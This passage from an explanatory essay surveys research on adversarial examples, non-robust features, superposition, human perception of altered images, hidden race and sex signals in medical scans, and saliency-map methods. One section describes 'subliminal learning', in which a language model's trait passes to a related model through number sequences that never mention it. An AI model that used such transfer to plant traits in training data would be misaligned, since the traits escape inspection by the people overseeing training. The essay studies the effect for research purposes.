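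They made robust and non-robust datasets with the MIT group's recipe and trained networks on them with all four methods. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from each network's internal activity. The relative usefulness of a dataset's features is this classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the worst relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the worst values were 0.134 for non-robust features and 0.672 for robust ones, even though non-robust features reached 0.645 under supervised learning. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that a network associates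 it with a class.

These features differ from a backdoor mark, which predicts the label because someone put it there. The networks in the deterministic experiment learned from altered photographs but could then classify unaltered ones, so the unaltered photographs must have contained something that predicted the label.

The low scores may also partly reflect what the methods learn. The non-robust images in this comparison are slightly altered photographs of random things, so one labelled "cat" may plainly show a truck. A method that never sees the label gains little from recording a faint cat pattern. If it is trained to fill in hidden patches, for instance, getting the truck right reduces its error much more than getting the cat pattern right. The linear classifier then has to predict "cat" from activity that mostly describes a truck, so it would fail even if the cat pattern were genuine.

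But that can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, this time starting from random noise, so the images contained no truck that could interfere with the pattern. The features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy under contrastive learning, but only 18.71% under supervised learning and 10.09% under masked image modelling. Guessing would give 10%. Each method seems to find useful patterns that the others mostly miss.

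Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Some attacks can still transfer between training methods. An attack based on the usual contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, and one based on a simplified version of the objective lowered it to 33.20%.

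Step 1 concerns what a particular model relies on, so usefulness across training methods is the wrong test for it, though a sensible one for someone who wants features that support many tasks. A doctor who asks why a supervised network classified a scan as malignant needs to know which features that network used, whether or not a diffusion model would have found them. Li and colleagues' results therefore do not refute step 1 for supervised classifiers. The results also give little hope that switching training methods would remove the problem, since each method tested had its own fragile features.

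### Measuring the mix

If some adversarial examples exploit bugs and others change useful features, the next thing to know is how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated this by asking whether an attack on one network also changes the answers of others. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting points, and averaged the four outputs. They then calculated

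score = distance between the average outputs for the original and the altered image / typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes

When an image of a cat is altered to look like a dog to the target network, a score of 1 means that the original and altered images differ as much to the other four networks as a real cat and a real dog do. A score near 0 means that the change barely affects the other four networks, so the attack exploits a bug in the target.

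Two checks support the measure. In the deterministic experiment, training on adversarial examples built not to transfer to other networks gave only 7.8% accuracy, compared with 33.4% for standard adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to both kinds of example. The standard ones kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while those built not to transfer returned to their original label 85.7% of the time, which suggests that they depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

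The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10 and were therefore mostly bugs. An attack's strength is the most it may change any pixel value, and 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

| Attack strength | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
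| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks on a standard network mostly exploit bugs, while strong ones almost always change features that other networks also use. The least visible perturbations are therefore the weakest evidence that networks rely on real signals people cannot perceive. But at an attack strength of 3/255, the standard network's accuracy had already fallen to 3.7%, and about 60% of the successful attacks scored above the threshold for changing shared features. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of attack, so the placement of that threshold is a choice.

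They also reduced the bugs without affecting the features by using sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. This cut the share of bugs at strength 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38 in the MIT group's overall measure of size, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This supports the MIT group's claim that removing bugs leaves another weakness.

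Crawford and colleagues then returned to the robust dataset, the processed photographs that had given standard networks some resistance to attack. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network with standard training on the robust dataset kept only 2.0%. At 3/255, the figures were 83.2% and 42.2%. An attack at 8/255 is much stronger than those the MIT group reported. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by the maximum gives an overall change of about 1.74, compared with 0.5 in the MIT group's attacks.

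Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness. A model trained contrastively on a robust dataset kept only 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks. They concluded that the features in the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Bugs would be the likely other source, but Crawford and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10. The network had mostly gone back to using fragile features.

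They confirmed this by applying the MIT group's recipe again with the network trained on the robust dataset. The resulting images looked like the photographs they started from, as those in the non-robust dataset do, and little like the class on their label. Crawford and colleagues suggest that a robust feature can contain many fragile ones, so a network can learn the fragile parts even from images meant to teach the whole robust feature. For step 5, this means that anyone who wants a network to avoid fragile features has to constrain how it learns as well as clean the training images.

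The score is based on the assumption that networks with different starting points share features but not faults. If all five networks had the same fault, it would count as a feature.

### Interference between features

Superposition could produce a fault of that kind. Gorton and Lewis, of the company Goodfire, start from the common assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in its internal activity. With more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles. If f_i is the direction of feature i and a_i its strength, then reading off feature j gives

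a_j + Σ a_i · (f_i · f_j), summed over every other feature i

Suppose the direction for "whiskers" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. If an attacker raises each of those features by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the whiskers reading, but the total interference is 0.5. In ordinary photographs, few of the 50 are active together, so the network can cancel their effect by subtracting a small constant. But an attacker can activate them all at once, and can do the same at the next layer.

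This would explain why perturbations look like noise, since none of the 50 features has anything to do with whiskers.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks with 100 artificial features and 20 dimensions, the arrangement that Elimadi later used. When each feature is absent from most inputs, features rarely interfere with each other, so the network stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each by changing its inputs by 10% of the average input size.

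Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, except for a dip in vulnerability when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, lowering the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

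Gorton and Lewis had no way to directly change superposition, or to measure it, in a real classifier, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They instead used sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to split internal activity into many features with only a few active at once. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also counted the active features during an attack. At the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack barely changed it. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had made the difference look larger.

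The ResNet18 results fit both the interference explanation and the MIT group's account. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, and an autoencoder should reconstruct its activity more easily, whatever caused the original vulnerability. An attack might also activate more features simply because the unfamiliar activity it produces takes more features to describe. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in a real network, or rule out other causes.

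The interference account also has to explain why a new network can learn from another network's adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations combine parts of useful features, but they did not test this. A new network would also need similar interference for the same combination to affect it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide some evidence for that. In artificial tasks where they controlled superposition precisely, networks trained on similar data developed similar interference, which could explain why attacks transfer. The perturbations found by a standard attack also aligned with those predicted from the overlaps between features. They present superposition as an addition to explanations based on the data. Their experiments show that it can cause vulnerability, but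 not that it is the main cause in image classifiers.

### Fragile parts of visible things

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) accept that networks use fragile features but doubt that those features are separate from what people see. A fragile feature might respond to a statistical accident unrelated to the object, or to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a part looks meaningless when an attack reproduces it on its own.

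To test whether these features are real signals or accidents of the model, researchers trained a network on deterministically relabelled photographs. They then tested it on images processed like those in the robust dataset, where only robust features should predict the label. If the network had learned only accidents, it should have scored below chance, because any visible features it had picked up would mislead it.

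It scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of photographs where chance is 11.1%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. Springer and colleagues conclude that some fragile features respond to the same patterns as robust ones. The ImageNet-9 result is reasonable evidence for this, but the lowest CIFAR-10 scores are too close to chance to add much support. Both results depend on the assumption that the processing removed every other useful pattern from the test images. The MIT group's robust dataset depends on the same assumption.

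A second experiment suggests that different networks share robust features more than fragile ones. A standard classifier correctly labelled 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images that carried the features of another standard classifier, and 79.9% of images that carried the features of a slightly robust one. Attacks designed on slightly robust classifiers were also much better at making other networks give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. If the features that networks share are often slightly robust, they may be less alien to people than the noise-like perturbations suggest.

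The network that Springer and colleagues trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs reached 21.9% accuracy on ordinary ones. The original experiment reached 43.7%, the highest of the four results, and the versions by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues reached about 33%. The set-ups differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but all four are well above chance, which makes the basic finding hard to dismiss.

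### Would better analysis after training be enough?

If perturbations work through interference between readable features, step 4 fails, because a good enough tool could list those features. The list might still be too long to use. The sparse autoencoder found an average of 126 active features per ordinary image in the last stage of ResNet18, and it did not reconstruct the activity perfectly.

However, superposition does not guarantee that the features are readable. The 100 features in the toy networks are numbers, and a network could superpose weak patterns that mean nothing to people as easily as it superposes ears and wheels. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, even a perfect analysis would return 10,000 entries that nobody can name, each predicting the label only slightly better than a coin toss. In that case the MIT group would be right that only a change in training can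 help.

The entanglement result falls in between. If a network relies on the texture of a dog's nose, an explanation that points to the nose is close to the truth and may be good enough for most purposes. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when the texture changes and the nose is still there.

Even if the interference account is correct, changing the training could still be worthwhile. Gorton and Lewis's results suggest that adversarially trained networks are easier to analyze after training, and researchers have tried to make language models easier to interpret by training them with sparse connections. Gorton and Lewis expect a tradeoff, since superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one.

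Researchers could decide between the accounts by taking perturbations that teach a new network, separating them into features, and asking people to name each one. Gorton and Lewis counted the features that an attack activates but did not report what they represent. The perturbations would also need to affect other networks, because many of the weakest attacks exploit bugs and would reveal little about what a network relies on in ordinary photographs.

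## What does it mean that people cannot perceive a feature?

The 2019 argument treats "people cannot perceive it" as a single condition, but people can miss a predictive pattern in at least four ways.

- The pattern may be too faint for the senses. In a well-known example, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda makes a network answer "gibbon". Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that the change is too small for an ordinary image file to store.
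- People may be able to see the pattern but not notice it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, describe networks that learned from photographs with one telltale pixel for each class. The networks looked for the pixel and ignored everything else. A person could see it too, once someone pointed it out.
- People may notice the pattern but have no name for it. Most people can tell two friends' voices apart on the phone, but few could say what the difference is.
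- People may miss the pattern now but be able to learn it. A beginner looking at an ultrasound scan sees grey blotches where a midwife sees a foot.

A pattern can also move from one group to another. Elsayed and colleagues report that people can see the change to the panda once it is magnified, but recognise no meaningful structure in it. The pattern was too faint to see, and now it is visible but has no name. A pattern requires a change to the training only if it stays meaningless to people even after someone has magnified it, pointed it out and tried to teach it to them.

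The formal definition of a non-robust feature does not separate these cases, because it depends only on whether an adversary with a chosen budget can destroy the feature's link to the label. The MIT group's usual budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 lets the adversary change one pixel by about 74 of 255 brightness levels in all three colours. A telltale pixel that stands out from its surroundings by that much would be non-robust, although anyone could see it. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary could change the pixel by only 15 levels, and the same feature would count as robust. The budget can also rule out changes that nobody would notice, such as sliding a photograph one pixel to the left, which may exceed it many times over.

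### Do people respond to adversarial images?

Three research groups have tested whether the patterns that fool networks also influence people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used conspicuous images, such as an abstract golden blob that a network classifies as a bagel. In most of their experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess the label. Each experiment had 200 participants, except one with 400. Dujmović and colleagues later used the same data to calculate the average agreement between participants and the network.

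| Images | Options | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels shown | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
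| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Every score is above chance, but several are not far above it. Zhou and Firestone's figures look much higher because they mostly counted how many participants beat chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants beat chance, but chance was one match in 48 pictures, so two matches were enough. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network by the same measure. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures.

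The scores also depend on which wrong answers the researchers offer. One picture contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network calls it a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess next to random labels, so Dujmović and colleagues replaced those with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Across ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with harder ones, where chance is 25%. The network chose from 1,000 labels and was over 99% confident. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images, and people did no better than chance on those.

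Participants were probably ruling out labels by colour and shape, which falls short of seeing what the network detects. Zhou and Firestone did find that people got better with practice at matching the static images to labels, and they suggest that training might help further. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could also have improved by elimination.

These images differ from those in the MIT group's argument, where small changes are spread across a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that this may reflect the limits of eyesight rather than the concepts people use to classify objects, because a network receives exact pixel values while a person looks at a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because recolouring an object or changing its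 pose also fools networks. In those cases, the networks use features that people "can see but ignore".

Elsayed and colleagues tested altered photographs on 38 people. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. For comparison, they also showed photographs with only the alteration turned upside down, which keeps its overall strength the same but hardly affects a network.

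Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the altered photographs than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the comparison images. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman et al., 2023) reports an experiment whose group sizes all match this one's, so it probably uses the same data. It reports an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the altered photographs than on the comparison images.

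An alteration might just make a picture harder to recognise. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues included trials where neither answer was right. For example, a person might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People picked the class the alteration targeted more than half of the time, so the alteration must have carried some information about that class.

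However, these alterations were visible, because Elsayed and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 32 of 255 levels. The alterations generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. The experiment shows that people with little time to look respond to some of the same patterns as networks, but not that they respond to changes they cannot see.

Veerabadran and colleagues reduced the alterations to as little as 2 levels per pixel value, about the same as the MIT group's largest change if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, they might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose which looked more like a cat.

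At 2 levels, people in that experiment picked the version altered towards the class in question 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the alteration. People gave different answers about the same pair when the question changed from one class to the other, so they were not just choosing the sharper picture. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the question sounds nonsensical and that participants may have interpreted it in different ways.

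The MIT group presumed that people rely on robust features alone, and the result makes that less likely. But it doesn't help much with explanations, because someone can lean slightly towards "cat" without being able to say what in the picture caused it.

How visible the patterns are also depends on the network used to make them. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with self-attention networks, which compare all parts of an image. When people had to choose which network's alterations looked more like the target class, they more often chose those made with the self-attention network. These alterations also followed the edges of objects more closely.

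### Race in medical scans

Medical images are a harder test than altered photographs, because doctors spend years learning to read them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one, and note that radiologists widely believe race is almost impossible to tell from a scan.

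The researchers measured performance by AUC. For Black patients, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect performance gives 1. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. It stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when the researchers tested networks on a collection not used to train them. The networks also worked on CT scans, X-rays of the hand and neck, and, less well, mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81.

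Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. They tested whether other information about the patients could predict it without the image, and they damaged or covered parts of the X-rays. The results in the table come from several collections, so small differences between them mean little.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
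| Diagnoses only | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| X-ray without its brightest areas, mostly bone | 0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-ray with the regions marked by a heat map covered | at least 0.67 |
| X-ray, after training on data with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

None of the obvious explanations alone accounts for how the networks predicted race from X-rays. They could do it from the broad shapes in an image or from its finest detail. When a filter removed everything but fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the image was an X-ray, but the networks still performed well. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

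The drop to 0.75 in the last row is larger than one would expect if disease does not explain the result. Disease may account for part of the signal, or balancing the data may have left too few images to train a good network. Gichoya and colleagues also could not be sure that removing the brightest areas removed all the bone. They mention an earlier experiment on 1,296 chest X-rays in which the AUC for race was only 0.66, and suggest that its training method may have lowered the score.

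The race signal shows that fragility is a poor guide to what people can perceive. The signal survives cropping, filtering and considerable loss of resolution, yet the researchers could not say what it looks like. They did not test it against adversarial perturbations, so it may still be non-robust in the formal sense.

It is also unclear which of the four ways of missing a pattern applies here. The evidence that experts cannot see the signal comes mainly from radiologists' beliefs about their own abilities, and Gichoya and colleagues did not try to teach anyone to see it. If the signal consists of many weak clues throughout the image, a doctor might see each one but be unable to combine them.

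The 2019 argument is about features that networks rely on, but a network may not rely on every feature it can learn. Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race. A network trained to detect pneumonia could find the same signal but might not use it. Gichoya and colleagues think diagnostic systems do appear to use it, because earlier research found that the systems' performance differs by race. Those differences could have other causes, which this experiment did not test for.

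### Teaching people to see the pattern

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, led to a similar surprise. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that could tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists the network's AUC as 0.97, with almost 1.8 million training images.

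Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. Another network, trained on 84,743 photographs, then reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. On 252 photographs from a different clinic, it was right 78.6% of the time. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, obtained an AUC of 0.80 for patients with a mixture of eye conditions. The signal seems to be real, but the AUC of 0.97 is the best result rather than a typical one.

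Some of the signal also comes from properties of the retina that people can name and measure. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that a statistical formula based on such properties identified sex correctly in 80.4% of cases. It compares this with 97% for AI, but that figure seems to be Poplin's AUC, not a percentage of correct answers. A fairer comparison might be the network with an AUC of 0.93, which was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the collection it had trained on. The patients came from different populations, but the gap between the formula and the network may be only a few percentage points. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) uses such measurements to place a retina on a scale from 0 to 1.

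Doctors can also learn to see the difference between male and female eyes. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network on about 3,300 photographs and used heat maps to see which parts of the retina affected its answers. The maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers then identified several features that differ between the sexes and taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. The ophthalmologists had at first done no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise. After they learned the features, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

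The ophthalmologists had looked at retinas throughout their careers without noticing a difference that they could learn to see in an experiment. The researchers started from a post-hoc explanation and taught the doctors, without changing the network. This is the best evidence against concluding that we must change a model's training because people cannot perceive a feature it uses.

But the doctors may have learned to predict the same label from real differences that the network uses only in part, or not at all. Heat maps show where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there, as Delavari and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper. The network in the training experiment was also weak, with an AUC of 0.73, so the more accurate networks may use patterns that no one has been taught.

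Chess offers another example of teaching people instead of changing the model. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They kept those that were new compared with human games and that another program could learn. They then showed four grandmasters some positions that illustrated each concept, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions involving the same concepts.

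Four players are too few to show how many people could learn such concepts, and all four were among the world's best. The grandmasters could see every piece and needed help only with what the arrangement meant, so their success is little evidence of whether people could learn from patterns too faint to see. A player could also choose the right move without understanding the program's reason for it.

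### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A network can pick up something in text that people do not, even though every character is visible. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In the experiment that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers. Although the numbers contain no mention of cats, the student sometimes develops the same obsession and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!"

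Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose weights anyone can download. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) then found it in another open model, Gemma 3 4B.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that they start from the same weights. When Cloud and colleagues paired a teacher with a student that had a different base model, the student generally did not pick up the trait. They also proved a result that suggests why. If the teacher's weights differ only slightly from the shared starting point, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A student that learns to continue numbers as the teacher does can therefore also pick up some of the teacher's liking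 for cats.

The numbers in Cloud's experiment differ from the altered photographs. The patterns in those photographs taught new networks with different architectures to recognise real cats, so they contained information about cats. The numbers pass on the trait only to a model closely related to the teacher. A person who studied them for years would probably not find anything that means "cat", and neither would most other language models. None of the four ways of missing a pattern describes this case well, because the information depends on the student's weights as much as on the text.

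*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* narrows the explanation further by attributing the effect to LoRA. This method adapts a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how it adapts models for customers. So the explanation could be right for the open models while the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have another cause.

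Inspecting training data for unwanted content would not catch a trait that passes on in this way. To prevent it, someone would have to consider which model produced the data and how the student learns from it, which supports the MIT group's emphasis on training. But the experiment only shows how a model acquires a trait, and people can easily understand a trait such as a fondness for cats once the model has it.

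### Artefacts that predict

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that a pattern that helps with prediction may be either a property of the object that people have not yet recognised or an artefact of how an instrument or a network processes its input. For example, a siren keeps the same note as it passes, but a listener hears its pitch change and can use the change to tell whether the ambulance is approaching or driving away. Someone who understands where an artefact comes from can decide whether to use it or remove it.

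The medical cases show how researchers can begin to tell the two apart. If the race signal came from one hospital's equipment or practices, a network trained there should fail elsewhere, but Gichoya and colleagues' networks worked almost as well on outside collections. They also worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. These tests make a local artefact unlikely, but they do not exclude one common to digital X-rays in general, and performance fell when the researchers used digitised versions of the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest separating the signals before the machine turns its measurements into an image, which would help to show whether the race signal is such an artefact.

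The evidence that networks detect a real property rather than an artefact is stronger for the retina, since doctors learned to recognise differences in its anatomy. At the outside clinic, the network with an AUC of 0.93 was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the area of sharpest vision. This suggests that it was using something in or near the fovea, though disease could also disturb an artefact that the network was using. Neither result explains everything that the most accurate networks detect.

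The distinction affects what a doctor needs from an explanation. Suppose a network detects heart disease partly from an unfamiliar pattern in a scan. If the pattern comes from the patient's blood vessels, the doctor may be able to learn it and should expect it to remain useful at another hospital. If it comes from the scanner's software, the network may be just as accurate, but only until the manufacturer updates that software.

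## Do feature attributions show what such a model relies on?

A doctor who wants to know whether a network relies on a patient's blood vessels or on the scanner's software would probably start with a heat map, which colours each pixel by its feature-attribution score. The map helps only if the scores reflect what the network relies on and the doctor can interpret them. Researchers have tested the scores in several ways, and the most popular methods of computing them have done badly on many of the tests.

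### How the methods compute their scores

For a network's score S for a class, the input gradient at pixel j is

gradient_j = ∂S/∂x_j

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Suppose a spam filter adds one point for each use of the word "prize", up to three points. For an email that uses the word five times, the gradient is 0 even though the word added three points, because one more or one fewer use would not change the score.

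Integrated gradients avoid this problem by starting from a baseline x̄, such as a black image or an empty email. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance:

IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_j dα

The gradient is 1 for the first three fifths of the path from 0 to 5 uses of "prize" and 0 after that. Its average is 0.6, so the attribution is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is correct.

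The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function on handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were identical. Their integrated gradients differed when the baseline was all zeros, because zero means black in one version and white in the other. The difference disappeared when both networks used a black baseline.

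SHAP estimates Shapley values. It starts from baseline values, usually drawn from the training data, and fills in the real values one feature at a time. Each feature's score is the average change it causes over every possible order:

SHAP_j = average over all orders of [S(with j filled in) − S(just before)]

If a bank's model approves only applicants who have a job and no debts, whichever fact is added last changes the decision, so each gets half the credit when averaged over both orders. A photograph has far too many pixels to calculate this exactly, so the standard software approximates it by blocking out groups of pixels.

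SmoothGrad tidies up another method's map E by averaging the maps of N noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) · Σ E(x + noise_i)

Two variants combine the same noisy maps differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

### An even haze

The classifier with one visible feature and 10,000 weak ones shows what a correct map can look like. If the visible feature is the shape of the ears, the most accurate classifier for that task calculates

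score = 2.94 · ears + 0.04 · (sum of the weak features)

and answers "cat" when the score is positive. The weight 2.94 is the logarithm of 95/5, the odds that the ears are right, and 0.04 is twice the weak features' average strength.

The gradient map therefore has one bright point, at 2.94, and 10,000 faint points, all at 0.04. It is the same for every animal. SmoothGrad gives the same map, because adding noise to the input doesn't change the gradient of a weighted sum. Integrated gradients and SHAP multiply each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is an average animal, with every feature at 0, the faint points become a speckle of positive and negative values, because each weak feature in a cat counts towards "dog" almost as often as towards "cat".

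These attribution maps are all faithful, but nobody could learn much from the haze or the speckle. A designer who wanted a clean picture would remove everything faint and keep the ears.

| Average contribution to the score | Ears | 10,000 weak features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with cat-like ears | +2.94 | +8.00 | +10.94 |
| Cat with dog-like ears | −2.94 | +8.00 | +5.06 |

The clean map leaves out 73% of the score for a cat with normal ears. For a cat with dog-like ears, the map shows only evidence for "dog", although the classifier labels about 90% of such animals "cat".

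A sentence would describe the classifier better than either map: "The classifier adds up 10,000 faint clues with equal weight, and together they usually outweigh the ears." This is true and easy to understand, but it does not help anyone judge whether the clues are legitimate. It can be this short only because the weights are equal, which is unlikely in a real network.

All the methods describe this classifier correctly because it is linear, but people cannot use the result. With deep networks, the scores may also be wrong.

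### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any faithful method should pass. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heat maps should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

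They also tested GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

| Method | After random weights | After shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map stays the same | Map still highlights most of the digit |
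| Integrated gradients | Map looks similar, but the signs change | Digit remains visible, but the signs change |

Judging integrated gradients maps by eye can be misleading. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of a network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, even though the ranking of its positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original ranking. The method multiplies by the input, and a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks like a bird. They got similar-looking pictures from an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

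Later work suggests that the results of these tests depend on how researchers set them up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and they produced different maps for a random network. In a picture of a single digit, a network has little else to respond to, so similar maps from trained and random networks may be weaker evidence against a method than they seem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradient unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, did respond to random weights.

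Passing is also weak evidence for a method. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass the first test, because its output would change with the weights.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

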